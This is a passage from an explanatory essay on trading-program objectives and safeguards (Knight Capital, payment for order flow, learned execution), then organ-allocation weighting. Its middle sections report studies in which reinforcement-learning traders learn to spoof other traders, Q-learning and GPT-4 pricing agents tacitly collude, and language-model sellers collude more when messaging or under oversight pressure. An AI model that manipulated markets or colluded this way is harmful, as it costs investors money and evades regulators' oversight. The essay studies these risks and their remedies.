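Knight Capital, an American broker, suffered similar-looking losses on 1 August 2012, but from a different cause. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new trading software. Orders reaching that server activated an old function that no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. Knight lost more than $460 million after trading more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

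The objective of filling 212 orders needed no improvement. A program that counted its purchases correctly would have stopped once it had filled them. Waddell & Reed's program, by contrast, appears to have carried out its instruction correctly.

Knight also did badly at noticing and correcting the failure. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During trading, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate safeguards.

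### Payment for order flow

Bad incentives didn't cause either company's disaster, but brokers that serve small investors can have a subtler problem with theirs. Many American brokers send their clients' orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill the orders themselves and pay the broker for the business. This practice is called *payment for order flow*. Small investors rarely know more than the wholesaler does, so the wholesaler can afford to pay the broker or give the client a slightly better price than the best public quote.

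If the wholesaler will give up a cent a share on an order for 1,000 shares, there is $10 to divide between the broker and the client, and any money the broker takes reduces the client's share. The broker's duty to seek the best price, known as *best execution*, is supposed to settle this in the client's favour. Clients find this duty hard to enforce because an investor who gets $20.004 for a share can't tell that another broker would have obtained $20.008.

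In its December 2020 case against Robinhood, the SEC said that large retail brokers typically passed about 80% of the wholesaler's concession to their clients and kept about 20%. It found that Robinhood had negotiated roughly the reverse, knowing that its clients would get worse prices. From October 2018 to June 2019, Robinhood nevertheless claimed on its website that its execution quality matched or beat that of its competitors. The SEC calculated that the inferior prices cost clients $34.1 million, after subtracting what they saved by paying no commission. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

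Defenders of the practice argue that it pays for free trading and that clients still get a better price than the public quote. Clients did save money on small orders, because Robinhood's rivals charged about $5 a trade for much of that period. Robinhood's own analysis found that its clients came out behind mainly on orders of more than 100 shares. But most large American brokers dropped their commissions in late 2019, so free trading no longer makes up for a bad price.

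The best experiment gives defenders of payment for order flow some support. In *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed about 85,000 trades of their own, sending identical orders through several brokers at the same time. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% depending on the account. Wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade, and the size of the payments did not explain the differences. A client's choice of broker therefore matters a great deal, but a broker that takes no payment doesn't necessarily get the best prices. The experiment could not test the effect of banning the payments altogether.

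Evidence from Britain comes closer to testing that. The British regulator effectively ended the practice in 2012, and the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, later found that the share of small trades made at the best quoted price rose from 65% in 2010 to more than 90% in 2014. Other things changed in British markets over those years, so the ban may not explain the whole increase.

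A 2024 European Union law bans these payments, and the last national exemptions expired on 30 June 2026. In the United States they are legal if brokers disclose them. In 2022 the SEC proposed making wholesalers compete for many small orders in auctions, but it withdrew the plan in 2025. A better optimiser doesn't help, because it would only make a broker more efficient at collecting the payments.

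### Programs that learn to execute

The Almgren-Chriss schedule is fixed before trading starts, and researchers have long hoped that a program could do better by learning to react. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006) trained such a program on a year and a half of Nasdaq order records. It obtained better prices than a simple rule that posts one order at a chosen price and sells whatever is left at the deadline. In *Double Deep Q-Learning for Optimal Execution*, Ning, Lin and Jaimungal (2018) tested a neural network on nine stocks, and it beat selling at a constant rate on most of them.

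These benchmarks are fairly easy to beat. Selling at a constant rate is the right plan only for a seller who is indifferent to risk and can predict nothing. Historical records have a more serious limitation, because the other traders in them never saw the program's orders. A researcher can work out which standing bids an order would have used up, but has to assume how everyone would have responded afterwards. That assumption hardly matters for a small order, but other traders' responses are most of the difficulty in executing a large one.

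Almgren and Chriss give another reason to expect modest savings. They calculated how much their sample seller of a million shares could gain by exploiting the way each ten-minute price change partly predicts the next. The gain ranged from $19 to $2,571 a day, depending on how strong the pattern was and how easily the stock traded. Selling the shares costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the gain doesn't grow with the size of the order. The calculation leaves out other skills a program might learn, such as judging when to wait for a buyer instead of accepting the current bid, so it doesn't rule out larger savings.

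JPMorgan told the *Financial Times* in 2017 that it was using one such program, LOXM, for European shares, and the Royal Bank of Canada launched another, Aiden, in 2020. Both banks have praised the results, but their praise is weak evidence because they are selling a service. A convincing test would assign real client orders at random to the learned program or the old one, then compare the worst results as well as the average.

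Aiden's first version aimed for the day's volume-weighted average price, a common industry benchmark. If one client's sales make up half of the day's trading, they also make up half of that average, so the program could push the price down sharply and still come close to its target. Comparing the client's sale price with the price at the start of the order avoids this flaw, but the result depends much more on luck. Programs that learn can also discover ways to influence other traders, and this problem grows when several such programs share a market.

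### Limits outside the formula

Most firms also set limits that apply however well a trade scores on the objective, and a laboratory result suggests that simple limits can achieve a lot. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which computer traders bidding at random captured nearly as much of the available gains as human traders. The computer traders needed only one rule, a ban on trades that lost money, and did much worse without it. However, the traders in the experiment knew exactly what each item was worth to them. A fund selling shares has no such number, so somebody has to decide on the lowest acceptable price.

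Waddell & Reed's program had no *price limit* of this kind. Its target of 9% of recent trading volume also served as a volume cap, but that cap rose whenever trading became frantic. A fixed cap would have limited the rate of selling however busy the market became. The company's earlier sale averaged fewer than 250 contracts a minute, compared with about 3,750 on 6 May.

A *kill switch* halts a program, and might have saved Knight most of its money. The exchange's five-second pause did something similar for a whole market, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses followed by an orderly reopening. Individual firms' switches carry more risk for the market. On 6 May, many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had systems that automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself, but so many withdrew that some sell orders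 met no real bids. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, some at a penny a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

Regulators have since made many of these limits compulsory. Since 2011, American brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors. A temporary rule after the crash paused trading in any covered stock that moved 10% in five minutes. In 2013, a pilot system of moving price bands began to replace that rule, and the SEC made the system permanent in 2019. Since 2018, European rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have price and volume limits and a kill switch. Knight's losses came a year after the American broker rule took effect, so requiring limits by law does not guarantee that they work.

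These limits make the worst results less bad but don't improve the objective. They can also prevent the program from finishing the sale. If the price falls below the pension fund's limit at three o'clock, the program can either stay within the limit or sell everything by the close, and someone at the fund has to decide which matters more.

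## Trading algorithms that learn

Price limits and kill switches guard against a program that goes wrong, but they do much less when every program works as its owner intended and the market still ends up worse. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes how that could happen. Jonathan Hall is a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the stability of Britain's financial system. In his account, a trader's main goal is return, but the common good is a stable, efficient market. The two usually go together, because a trader who buys underpriced shares pushes their price up towards what they are worth, and everyone else can then rely on that price. But no trader's objective function includes market stability, so a program can give its owner exactly what they wanted while making the market work less well.

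### Val and Flo

Hall imagines two trading programs built on neural networks. One, which he calls Val, estimates what an asset is worth and buys it when it is cheap. At first Val improves the market by making prices more accurate. Investors move their money to whoever earns the most, so human traders who can't keep up leave the business. Hall saw this happen in trading on economic announcements. Early in his career he prepared several trades before the American employment figures came out, then rushed to send the right one. He says no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

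Problems arise later if one kind of model directs most of the money. Each trade earns less as more money goes into the same opportunities, so firms borrow more to keep up their returns, and a surprise then hits all of them at once. Hall compares this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that almost collapsed after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. He expects programs trained on different data to be less varied than human traders, but admits that this is an intuition and that they could be just as varied.

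Hall's other program, Flo, predicts what other traders will do. If a share is cheap but Flo predicts more selling, it sells too, which pushes the price further below the share's value. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann described a version of this in 1990, showing that well-informed speculators can profit by buying ahead of investors who chase rising prices. Their buying raises the price, which attracts those investors, and the speculators then sell to them. Hall worries that a program might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and start making shocks worse, which nobody would notice on an ordinary day. He described this as a possible future, not something he saw in markets in 2024.

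### A laboratory market

The most detailed evidence for one of Hall's fears, that such programs would collude, comes from a simulation. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extend a standard model of share trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Trading takes place in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The asset takes a new value.
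2. *Noise traders* place an order that has nothing to do with the value.
3. A few *informed speculators*, who know the value but not the noise traders' order, decide how much to buy or sell.
4. A market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, sets the price. He wants it close to the true value but also wants to avoid holding too large a stock.
5. *Information-insensitive investors*, who look only at the price, buy less the higher it is.

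A small example shows what the speculators could gain from restraint. Suppose a share is worth $3 more than its current price, only two speculators know this, and each 100 shares they buy adds one cent to the price they pay for every share. The example leaves out noise traders and fixes how much each order moves the price, whereas in the full model the market maker chooses this.

| What the speculators do | Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
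|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 10,000 each | $2.00 | $10,000 each |
| Both hold back | 7,500 each | $1.50 | $11,250 each |
| Only one holds back | 11,250 and 7,500 | $1.88 | $12,656 and $8,438 |

When both speculators compete, neither can earn more by changing its order alone. Together they would earn 12.5% more by holding back, as much as a single monopolist would. The extra money, called a *supracompetitive profit*, comes from whoever sold them the shares. The price also becomes less informative to the public, because it moves only half of the way to the true value, instead of two-thirds under competition. But either speculator could earn another $1,406 in a single round by buying 11,250 shares, so restraint will not last unless something discourages cheating.

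### Learning to punish

In Dou and colleagues' simulations the speculators are programs that use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much every possible order is worth in every situation. After a round, it corrects the estimate for the order it has just placed:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + discounted value of the best order next round).

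Dou and colleagues call α, a number between 0 and 1, the forgetting rate because a high α gives recent results more weight and old ones less. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. It cannot send messages to its rivals or see their orders. The only past information it keeps is the previous round's value and price.

That is enough for a *price-trigger strategy*, in which the programs hold back as long as the price stays near the level it would have if they all held back. If the price strays too far, they all go back to competing. In the example, a program that cheats gains $1,406 once but loses $1,250 in each later round of competition, so two such rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable unless the program gives future profits little weight. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described this kind of arrangement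 among human firms in 1984, and Dou and colleagues' programs arrived at it through trial and error.

The strategy works only if a program can detect cheating from the price. The cheat in the example buys 3,750 extra shares and raises the price by 37.5 cents, but a chance order of the same size from the noise traders would raise it just as much. The cheating is obvious if noise traders' orders rarely exceed a few hundred shares, but a program can't detect it if those orders often reach 20,000.

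Collusion by punishment also requires fairly inefficient prices. Where the information-insensitive investors respond strongly to price, they do little to push it away from the true value, and the speculators' own orders reveal much of what they know, leaving little profit to protect. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational speculators cannot use punishment to sustain collusion when either noise or price efficiency is high. When both are low, collusion gets stronger if there are fewer speculators or if they are more patient. As collusion strengthens, the market becomes less liquid, meaning that orders move the price more, and prices reveal less about value.

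Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had found similar behaviour in ordinary pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), two Q-learning sellers repeatedly set prices for competing products. Their profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both returned to high prices within several rounds. This retaliation shows that something was holding the high prices in place, whereas high prices alone could have meant that the programs had simply failed to learn how to compete.

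### Failing to learn to compete

In noisy or efficient markets, Dou and colleagues' programs never learned to punish each other, but they still earned profits above the competitive level. The cause was a flaw in how the programs learned, which the researchers call *over-pruning*.

Suppose that a cautious order reliably earns $100, while an aggressive one earns $110 on average but varies a lot, and the program has estimated both correctly. Then noise traders push the price the wrong way, and the aggressive order loses $300. If α is 0.1 and we ignore future rounds, the estimate for the aggressive order falls from $110 to $69. The program switches to the cautious order and, apart from occasional random tries, stops collecting the results that would correct the mistake. A lucky round has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps placing aggressive orders, which bring its estimate back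 towards the true average but also expose it to the next unlucky round. With an α of 0.01, the same loss would lower the estimate only to about $106, and the program would keep placing aggressive orders.

Eventually all the programs trade cautiously, so they each make more money than if they had competed. Each could earn more by trading more aggressively, but it does not because the values in its table are wrong. Dou and colleagues describe the price-trigger strategy as collusion through "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning as collusion through "artificial stupidity".

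Reducing noise makes punishment more effective but over-pruning less severe, so a regulator who made trading less noisy could strengthen collusion in one market and weaken it in another. Greater patience also makes punishment more effective but has little effect on over-pruning. Information-insensitive investors lose most when programs punish each other, while noise traders lose most when programs over-prune.

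### How far the simulation carries

According to Hall, who cites a 2024 version of the paper, the programs' profits in some environments came close to those of a full cartel, and both liquidity and the information in prices fell. Dou and colleagues describe their work as qualitative and as a proof of concept, so we can't use their figures to estimate how much learning traders would cost investors on a real exchange.

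One reason for doubt is that every speculator in the simulation runs the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps both kinds of collusion but isn't necessary for either. They expect real firms' algorithms to be similar, partly because many build on the same underlying models. They also argue that no firm would want a better algorithm, since its rivals would respond with better ones of their own until nobody made much money. This last argument is the weakest part of the paper, because trading firms have spent heavily for decades on being slightly faster or cleverer than each other, even though they would all save money by stopping. A firm that privately fixed its over-pruning could profit until the others found out, which is the same temptation that breaks up cartels.

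Q-learning is also very slow. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour settled. A program can run that many rounds in a simulation, but in a live market, rivals' methods and market conditions would change long before it finished. Adding competitors also weakens the result. In the same experiments, average profits rose 85% of the way to the monopoly level with two sellers, but only 64% with three and 56% with four. Popular shares attract far more traders than that, though some markets for bonds and derivatives have only a handful of serious dealers.

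Petrol stations provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stations without local competitors did not raise their margins when they appeared to adopt it. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station to understand its customers. But the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, and they couldn't examine the software itself. There is no comparable evidence for learning programs that trade shares.

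### Is it collusion?

Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at the investment firm AQR, objects that collusion without an agreement is not collusion. American law largely supports his view. The Sherman Act, the country's main law against cartels, prohibits a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and courts have long allowed rivals to keep prices high merely by watching each other. If a program does only what a sensible trader could lawfully do alone, it seems odd to accuse its owner of running a cartel.

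Economists usually reply that, by their definition, firms collude if they keep profits high by rewarding restraint and punishing its absence, whether or not they ever communicate. On this definition, Calvano and colleagues' sellers colluded, and so did Dou and colleagues' programs in quiet markets. However, programs that over-prune are each too cautious and don't punish anyone, so Brown's objection applies to them with more force.

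The other reply is that investors lose the same money either way, which is true but supports changing the rules of the market more than prosecuting anybody. The law relies on agreements because they leave evidence and firms can choose not to make them. A firm whose program learned restraint by itself may have no messages to hand over and may never have chosen that behaviour. What the behaviour is called therefore matters less than the fact that a legal test designed for human cartels can miss a loss of competition when each program is just pursuing its own profit.

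### Learning to manipulate

Programs can also learn to mislead other traders, and the law on this is clearer. *Spoofing*, which means faking demand with orders that a trader intends to cancel, is illegal whether one trader does it or several. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd put a reinforcement-learning trader into a simulated share market and rewarded it only for profit. It discovered by itself that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. Takanobu Mizuta obtained a similar result in 2020 with a program that improved its strategy by repeatedly selecting and recombining the most profitable versions. He did not instruct it to manipulate prices, but it arrived at manipulation as its best strategy.

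These results depend on the simulated traders being easy to fool. If they treat every visible order as sincere, it isn't surprising that a program learns to exploit them, and real traders have learned to distrust large orders that keep disappearing. Still, the simulated traders did respond to the program's orders. A program trained only on historical records can't discover spoofing, because nobody in those records reacts to its orders. A simulation that better teaches a program to anticipate the effect of its own orders therefore also better teaches it to manipulate other traders.

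To discourage spoofing, Byrd trained a second program to recognise it and used its output to lower the trading program's reward. The trading program stopped spoofing and remained profitable, but earned less than it could have. This is an encouraging technical result, but a firm that fixes its program gives up money that a less careful rival can keep, so firms may need some outside pressure to make the fix.

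Hall suggests a broader version, in which firms train programs like Flo to follow the regulators' rule book. He takes the idea from Anthropic, an AI company that trained a language model to follow a written "constitution". He thinks each firm would need to adapt the rules to its own model and keep reinforcing them as the model learned, because neural networks can forget old lessons when they learn new ones. For now the human manager is still responsible for what the program does, and Hall thinks this may be enough.

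### Language models as traders

A large language model can set prices or trade without first going through a million rounds, so one of the main reasons for doubting the Q-learning results doesn't apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices, sales and profits, and leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperating with the other seller.

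The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version told the agent to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The other reminded it that pricing below its competitor usually sells more units. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to noticeably higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write either instruction without thinking about competitors. The agents' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars, and the researchers' tests suggested that these passages contributed to the high prices.

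*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used language models as sellers in a market closer to a stock exchange. In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, and a trade takes place whenever two offers match. The models colluded more when they could send each other messages, and some colluded more readily than others. Pressure from authority figures, such as warnings about oversight or demands for urgent results, also changed their behaviour. Sellers that exchange messages are much more like an ordinary cartel than Dou and colleagues' programs, which did not communicate, and existing law is better equipped to deal with such sellers.

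Stronger models might compete harder in noisy markets and collude more successfully in quiet ones with few traders. Some ability is certainly necessary for collusion. In Fish and colleagues' first tests, several older models could not reliably find the best price even when they had no competitor, whereas GPT-4 could. But the Q-learning results suggest that greater ability could either weaken or strengthen collusion. A better learner should be less prone to over-pruning, and Dou and colleagues accept that advanced algorithms can disrupt collusion of that kind. A better learner should also be quicker to recognise cheating and the benefit of punishing it. The models in these experiments are now well behind the best available. A comparison between old and new ones would be most informative if it forced one agent to deviate from the collusive strategy, as Calvano and colleagues did.

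### What central banks have seen

Central bankers' warnings have become more frequent but still mostly concern the future. In 2024 Hall cited a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, which found that firms trading with their own money widely used machine learning, mainly simple statistical methods rather than neural networks. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might become useful. Some trading programs that learn were already in use by then. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning. They also report that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading were already behaving cooperatively without human input.

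Hall told a committee of MPs one October that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Les Commons, MNI, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the warning was about what such agents could do.

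The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, does cite real incidents, which it says have illustrated how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and groups of them. But its summary connects this difficulty mainly with cyberattacks and operational failures, not with trading. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions limited. The committee expects that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent met its intended objective, which is close to Hall's original point.

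A survey that the Bank and Britain's financial conduct regulator published in October 2026 gives an idea of how much freedom firms allow their agents. Business Quarter reports that 80% of those who answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so these percentages don't show how many agents were trading. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June that investors were mostly using AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*).

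American officials use similarly conditional language. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned of herd behaviour and of self-learning algorithms that could manipulate and destabilise markets. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. Their reasons were cyberattacks, complicated AI-related financing and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings would set off a broad fall in share prices. CNA did not list collusion between trading programs among these concerns, so the figure is weaker support for Barr's warning than it appears. Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, was more explicit about the evidence. American Banker's *Cook sees risk in gen AI manipulated financial trading* quotes her attributing the finding that trading algorithms can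 learn to collude to "recent theoretical studies".

In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, are now simulating a market in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. This could show whether more capable traders behave like Dou and colleagues' simple ones. But to find out whether programs are colluding on a real exchange, a regulator will also need records of what each program tried to do, because it can't tell from prices alone whether the programs are punishing each other or are just cautious.

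## Weighing conflicting goals: organ allocation

The owner of a trading program usually wants profit, which is a single number. A body that allocates donor organs wants to save the sickest patients, choose recipients who will live a long time with the organ, give everyone a fair chance and keep transport short. There aren't enough organs to meet all these goals, so every allocation rule sacrifices some of one goal for another. Engineers have several standard methods for making these tradeoffs, and different methods can choose different patients for the same organ.

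### What a weighted sum misses

The most common method is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies the score on each goal by a trade-off weight and adds the results. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals. All three lie on the Pareto frontier, because switching from any one to another improves the score on one goal and lowers it on the other. If the first goal has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the sums are 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). At least one of 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*) is always 5 or more, so the middle option never has the highest sum, whatever the weights.

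On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two points, and maximising a weighted sum can never select a point below such a line. A compromise worth (6, 6) would lie above the line and would win whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6. This limitation matters less for repeated decisions, because alternating between the extremes averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both goals. However, a patient who dies during a round that favoured the other goal does not benefit from that average.

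Some other methods can select the middle option. A *hard constraint* might require at least 3 points on each goal, which only (4, 4) satisfies. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and if they choose 5, no option qualifies. Another method is to select the option whose lowest score is highest. This also selects (4, 4), but it would rank (4, 4) above (3.9, 100), and it makes sense only if a point means the same on both scales. Philosophers usually apply this rule to people, to maximise the welfare of whoever is worst off.

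A *strict priority order* uses the second goal only to break ties on the first. It leads to one extreme of the trade-off, because it gives up any amount of the second goal for the smallest gain in the first. This suits goals that should always come first, such as not transplanting an organ that the patient's body will certainly reject.

Institutions that ration scarce goods have often used simpler principles. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) draws on the philosopher Jon Elster to distinguish helping whoever is in greatest need, whoever will end up best off, and whoever will improve the most. Suppose a transplant would extend Ann's remaining life from half a year to three years, Bob's from four years to nine, and Cal's from two years to eight. Ann has the greatest need, Bob would have the best outcome, and Cal would gain the most. Das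 notes that transplant systems commonly favour the sickest because people dislike the idea that society could abandon them, even where treating healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall.

### Goals without a common unit

All these methods assume that a suitable rule exists. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that some options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. A committee might be unable to choose between a rule that saves ten more lives a year and one that gives rural patients equal access. If the two were equally good, raising the first to eleven lives would make it better, so if the committee still can't choose, the rules weren't equally good.

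A weighted sum can't represent a hard choice, because it always ranks one option higher or declares a tie. Calculating the Pareto frontier doesn't identify hard choices either. A rule that saves a thousand lives for an extra dollar is on the same frontier as one that saves nobody and costs nothing, yet few people would find it hard to choose between them. Wang describes a study of liver allocation in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of configurations of seven distribution schemes. They could eliminate any configuration that did worse than another on every measure, but left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

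A minority of philosophers think that a best option exists in such cases but we don't know which it is. A more practical reply is that every decision implies a weight. A committee that sends a liver 500 miles to a sicker patient has given some weight to her urgency, so it might as well publish that weight. Publishing it would help expose inconsistencies, such as accepting 500 extra miles for one patient but refusing 50 for another with the same need.

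However, one decision reveals only a range of weights, and doesn't show that any of them is right. The reply is also false as a claim about weighted sums, because a committee could deliberately choose (4, 4) from the three options above, and no weights would lead to that choice.

### Two patients and one organ

Suppose that patient 1 scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.3 on expected benefit, while patient 2 scores 0.4 and 0.7. If urgency has weight *w* and benefit has the rest, patient 1 gets the organ when

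0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) > 0.4*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*).

This simplifies to 0.5*w* > 0.4(1 − *w*), so patient 1 gets the organ once *w* exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44. An optimiser can calculate this threshold exactly, but it cannot determine from the four scores whether urgency should have a weight of 0.40 or 0.50.

The organ could also go to the wrong patient because a prediction is wrong. If patient 2's true benefit is 0.6, the threshold is really 0.375, and a committee that chose a weight of 0.40 would give the organ to patient 2 even though its own values favoured patient 1. Even if every prediction is accurate, "benefit" might count only the next few years. If patient 1 is 25 years old, that measure leaves out most of what she stands to gain. Real allocation systems have had trouble with weights, predictions and measures, and each problem needs a different fix.

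### Lungs in the United States

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) supervises, sets the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States. In March 2023 it adopted *continuous distribution* for lungs, in which each candidate gets a single score out of 100 for each donor. Earlier rules grouped candidates by distance, so a patient just outside a boundary could rank below a much healthier one just inside it. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the score's original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026.

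| Goal | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Access for children and past living donors | 25 | 23.61 |
| Help for patients who are biologically hard to match | 15 | 14.17 |
| Efficient placement (short distances) | 10 | 15 |

The OPTN based the original weights partly on surveys in which patients, professionals and members of the public compared the goals. Valapour and colleagues describe several rounds of revealed-preference analysis, which infers weights from people's choices instead of asking them for numbers. Analysts also simulated the effects of different weights on past patients and donors. The designers kept the components separate so the OPTN could adjust each weight as the community's values changed.

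The OPTN made its first correction after only six months, changing the score in September 2023 to improve access for patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors. The fault seems to have been in the points rather than in any forecast, because this restriction was already well known. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that the new system appears to have improved access for women and short patients but that type O patients remain at a disadvantage.

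Inaccurate prediction of survival after a transplant is harder to fix. Physician's Weekly's *Limitations of Refining LAS Models to Discriminate Performances* summarises a test by Dalton and colleagues of seven models of survival before and after a lung transplant. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.84 and 0.93 for patients on the waiting list, but only between 0.58 and 0.61 for patients who had received a transplant. Machine-learning models such as random forests did no better than the existing formula. The post-transplant scores may be low partly because doctors had already excluded the patients most likely to do badly. Even so, almost a quarter of the allocation score depends on forecasts of survival after a transplant, which are only slightly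 better than chance at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive.

### The dispute over distance

The 2026 change responded to a different problem. The organisations that recover organs are supposed to offer them in the order of the ranking, but they had increasingly skipped down the list, often to place an organ faster. HRSA found that this *allocation out of sequence* had risen since continuous distribution began. An HRSA representative said it affected about 15% of lungs in 2024, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of a lung committee meeting. The OPTN's Board asked the committee to consider changes that would make the ranking easier to follow.

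The committee studied simulations of three new distance scales at several weights. With the scale and 15% weight that the Board eventually adopted, lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less, and the first 25 candidates came from 14 hospitals instead of 16. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the simulation's margin of error. Children and the shortest candidates got slightly fewer transplants. The shortest candidates, many of them women, already had the lowest transplant rates.

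On 17 November 2025, twelve committee members recommended keeping the weights unchanged while they monitored the trend. Nine chose the 15% option as the best of the three if the Board insisted on a change, and three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

Going from 10% to 15% sounds modest, but the new distance scale matters more than the new weight. Under the old formula, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points. We can compare this with urgency, for which the new formula gives

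23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

points, where *d* is the number of days the candidate can expect to live in the coming year without a transplant. Consider two candidates who differ only in distance and urgency, and suppose that the nearer one should survive the whole year. Before the change, the farther candidate ranked higher if her own expectation was below about 275 days. Now it must be below about 102 days. Raising the weight to 15% on the old scale would have lowered the figure only to about 244. A survey that asks people how much distance should count, without showing them the scale, therefore leaves most of this trade-off undecided.

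Committee members had good reasons to doubt that the old weight caused the problem. Skipping had already fallen close to its level before continuous distribution, while the weight was still 10%. One member pointed out that each hospital has an hour to answer a first notification and then 30 minutes for each patient, so working through 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours wherever the hospitals are. A representative of the national transplant registry warned that a higher weight might increase skipping, as hospitals tried to make up for their short and type O patients' reduced access.

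HRSA's representative replied that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 rules had changed allocation most, and much less in the West. Thomas Kaleekal, a doctor who attended the November meeting as a committee member, later supported the change in a public comment to the OPTN. He argued that skipping patients was unfair to them, and thought it significant that the rate of skipping had dropped sharply once regulators paid attention. The drop suggests that much of the skipping was avoidable, but it is also an argument for enforcing the old ranking.

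The evidence suggests that the problem is mainly people not following the ranking, which changing a weight can't directly fix. A new weight might make the ranking easier to follow, but it would also change who comes first. RT Magazine reports that researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the amendment and found that it would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates. The magazine also reports that patients with blood type O and others who are hard to match would lose more priority under a policy that emphasises distance.

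The Lung Transplant Foundation (a patient group) and an international society of transplant specialists oppose both the change and the decision to make it before asking for public comment. The OPTN took comments until July 2026, and the amendment expires 12 months after taking effect unless the Board adopts a permanent version. Its effects will be difficult to judge in that time. The registry's representative told the committee that waiting-list deaths are too rare for a short trial to show a clear difference, and that patients might instead be sicker by the time they receive a transplant. In June 2026, staff were still developing public reports that would show out-of-sequence allocation separately for each organ (OPTN, 2026).

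### Where other American organs stand

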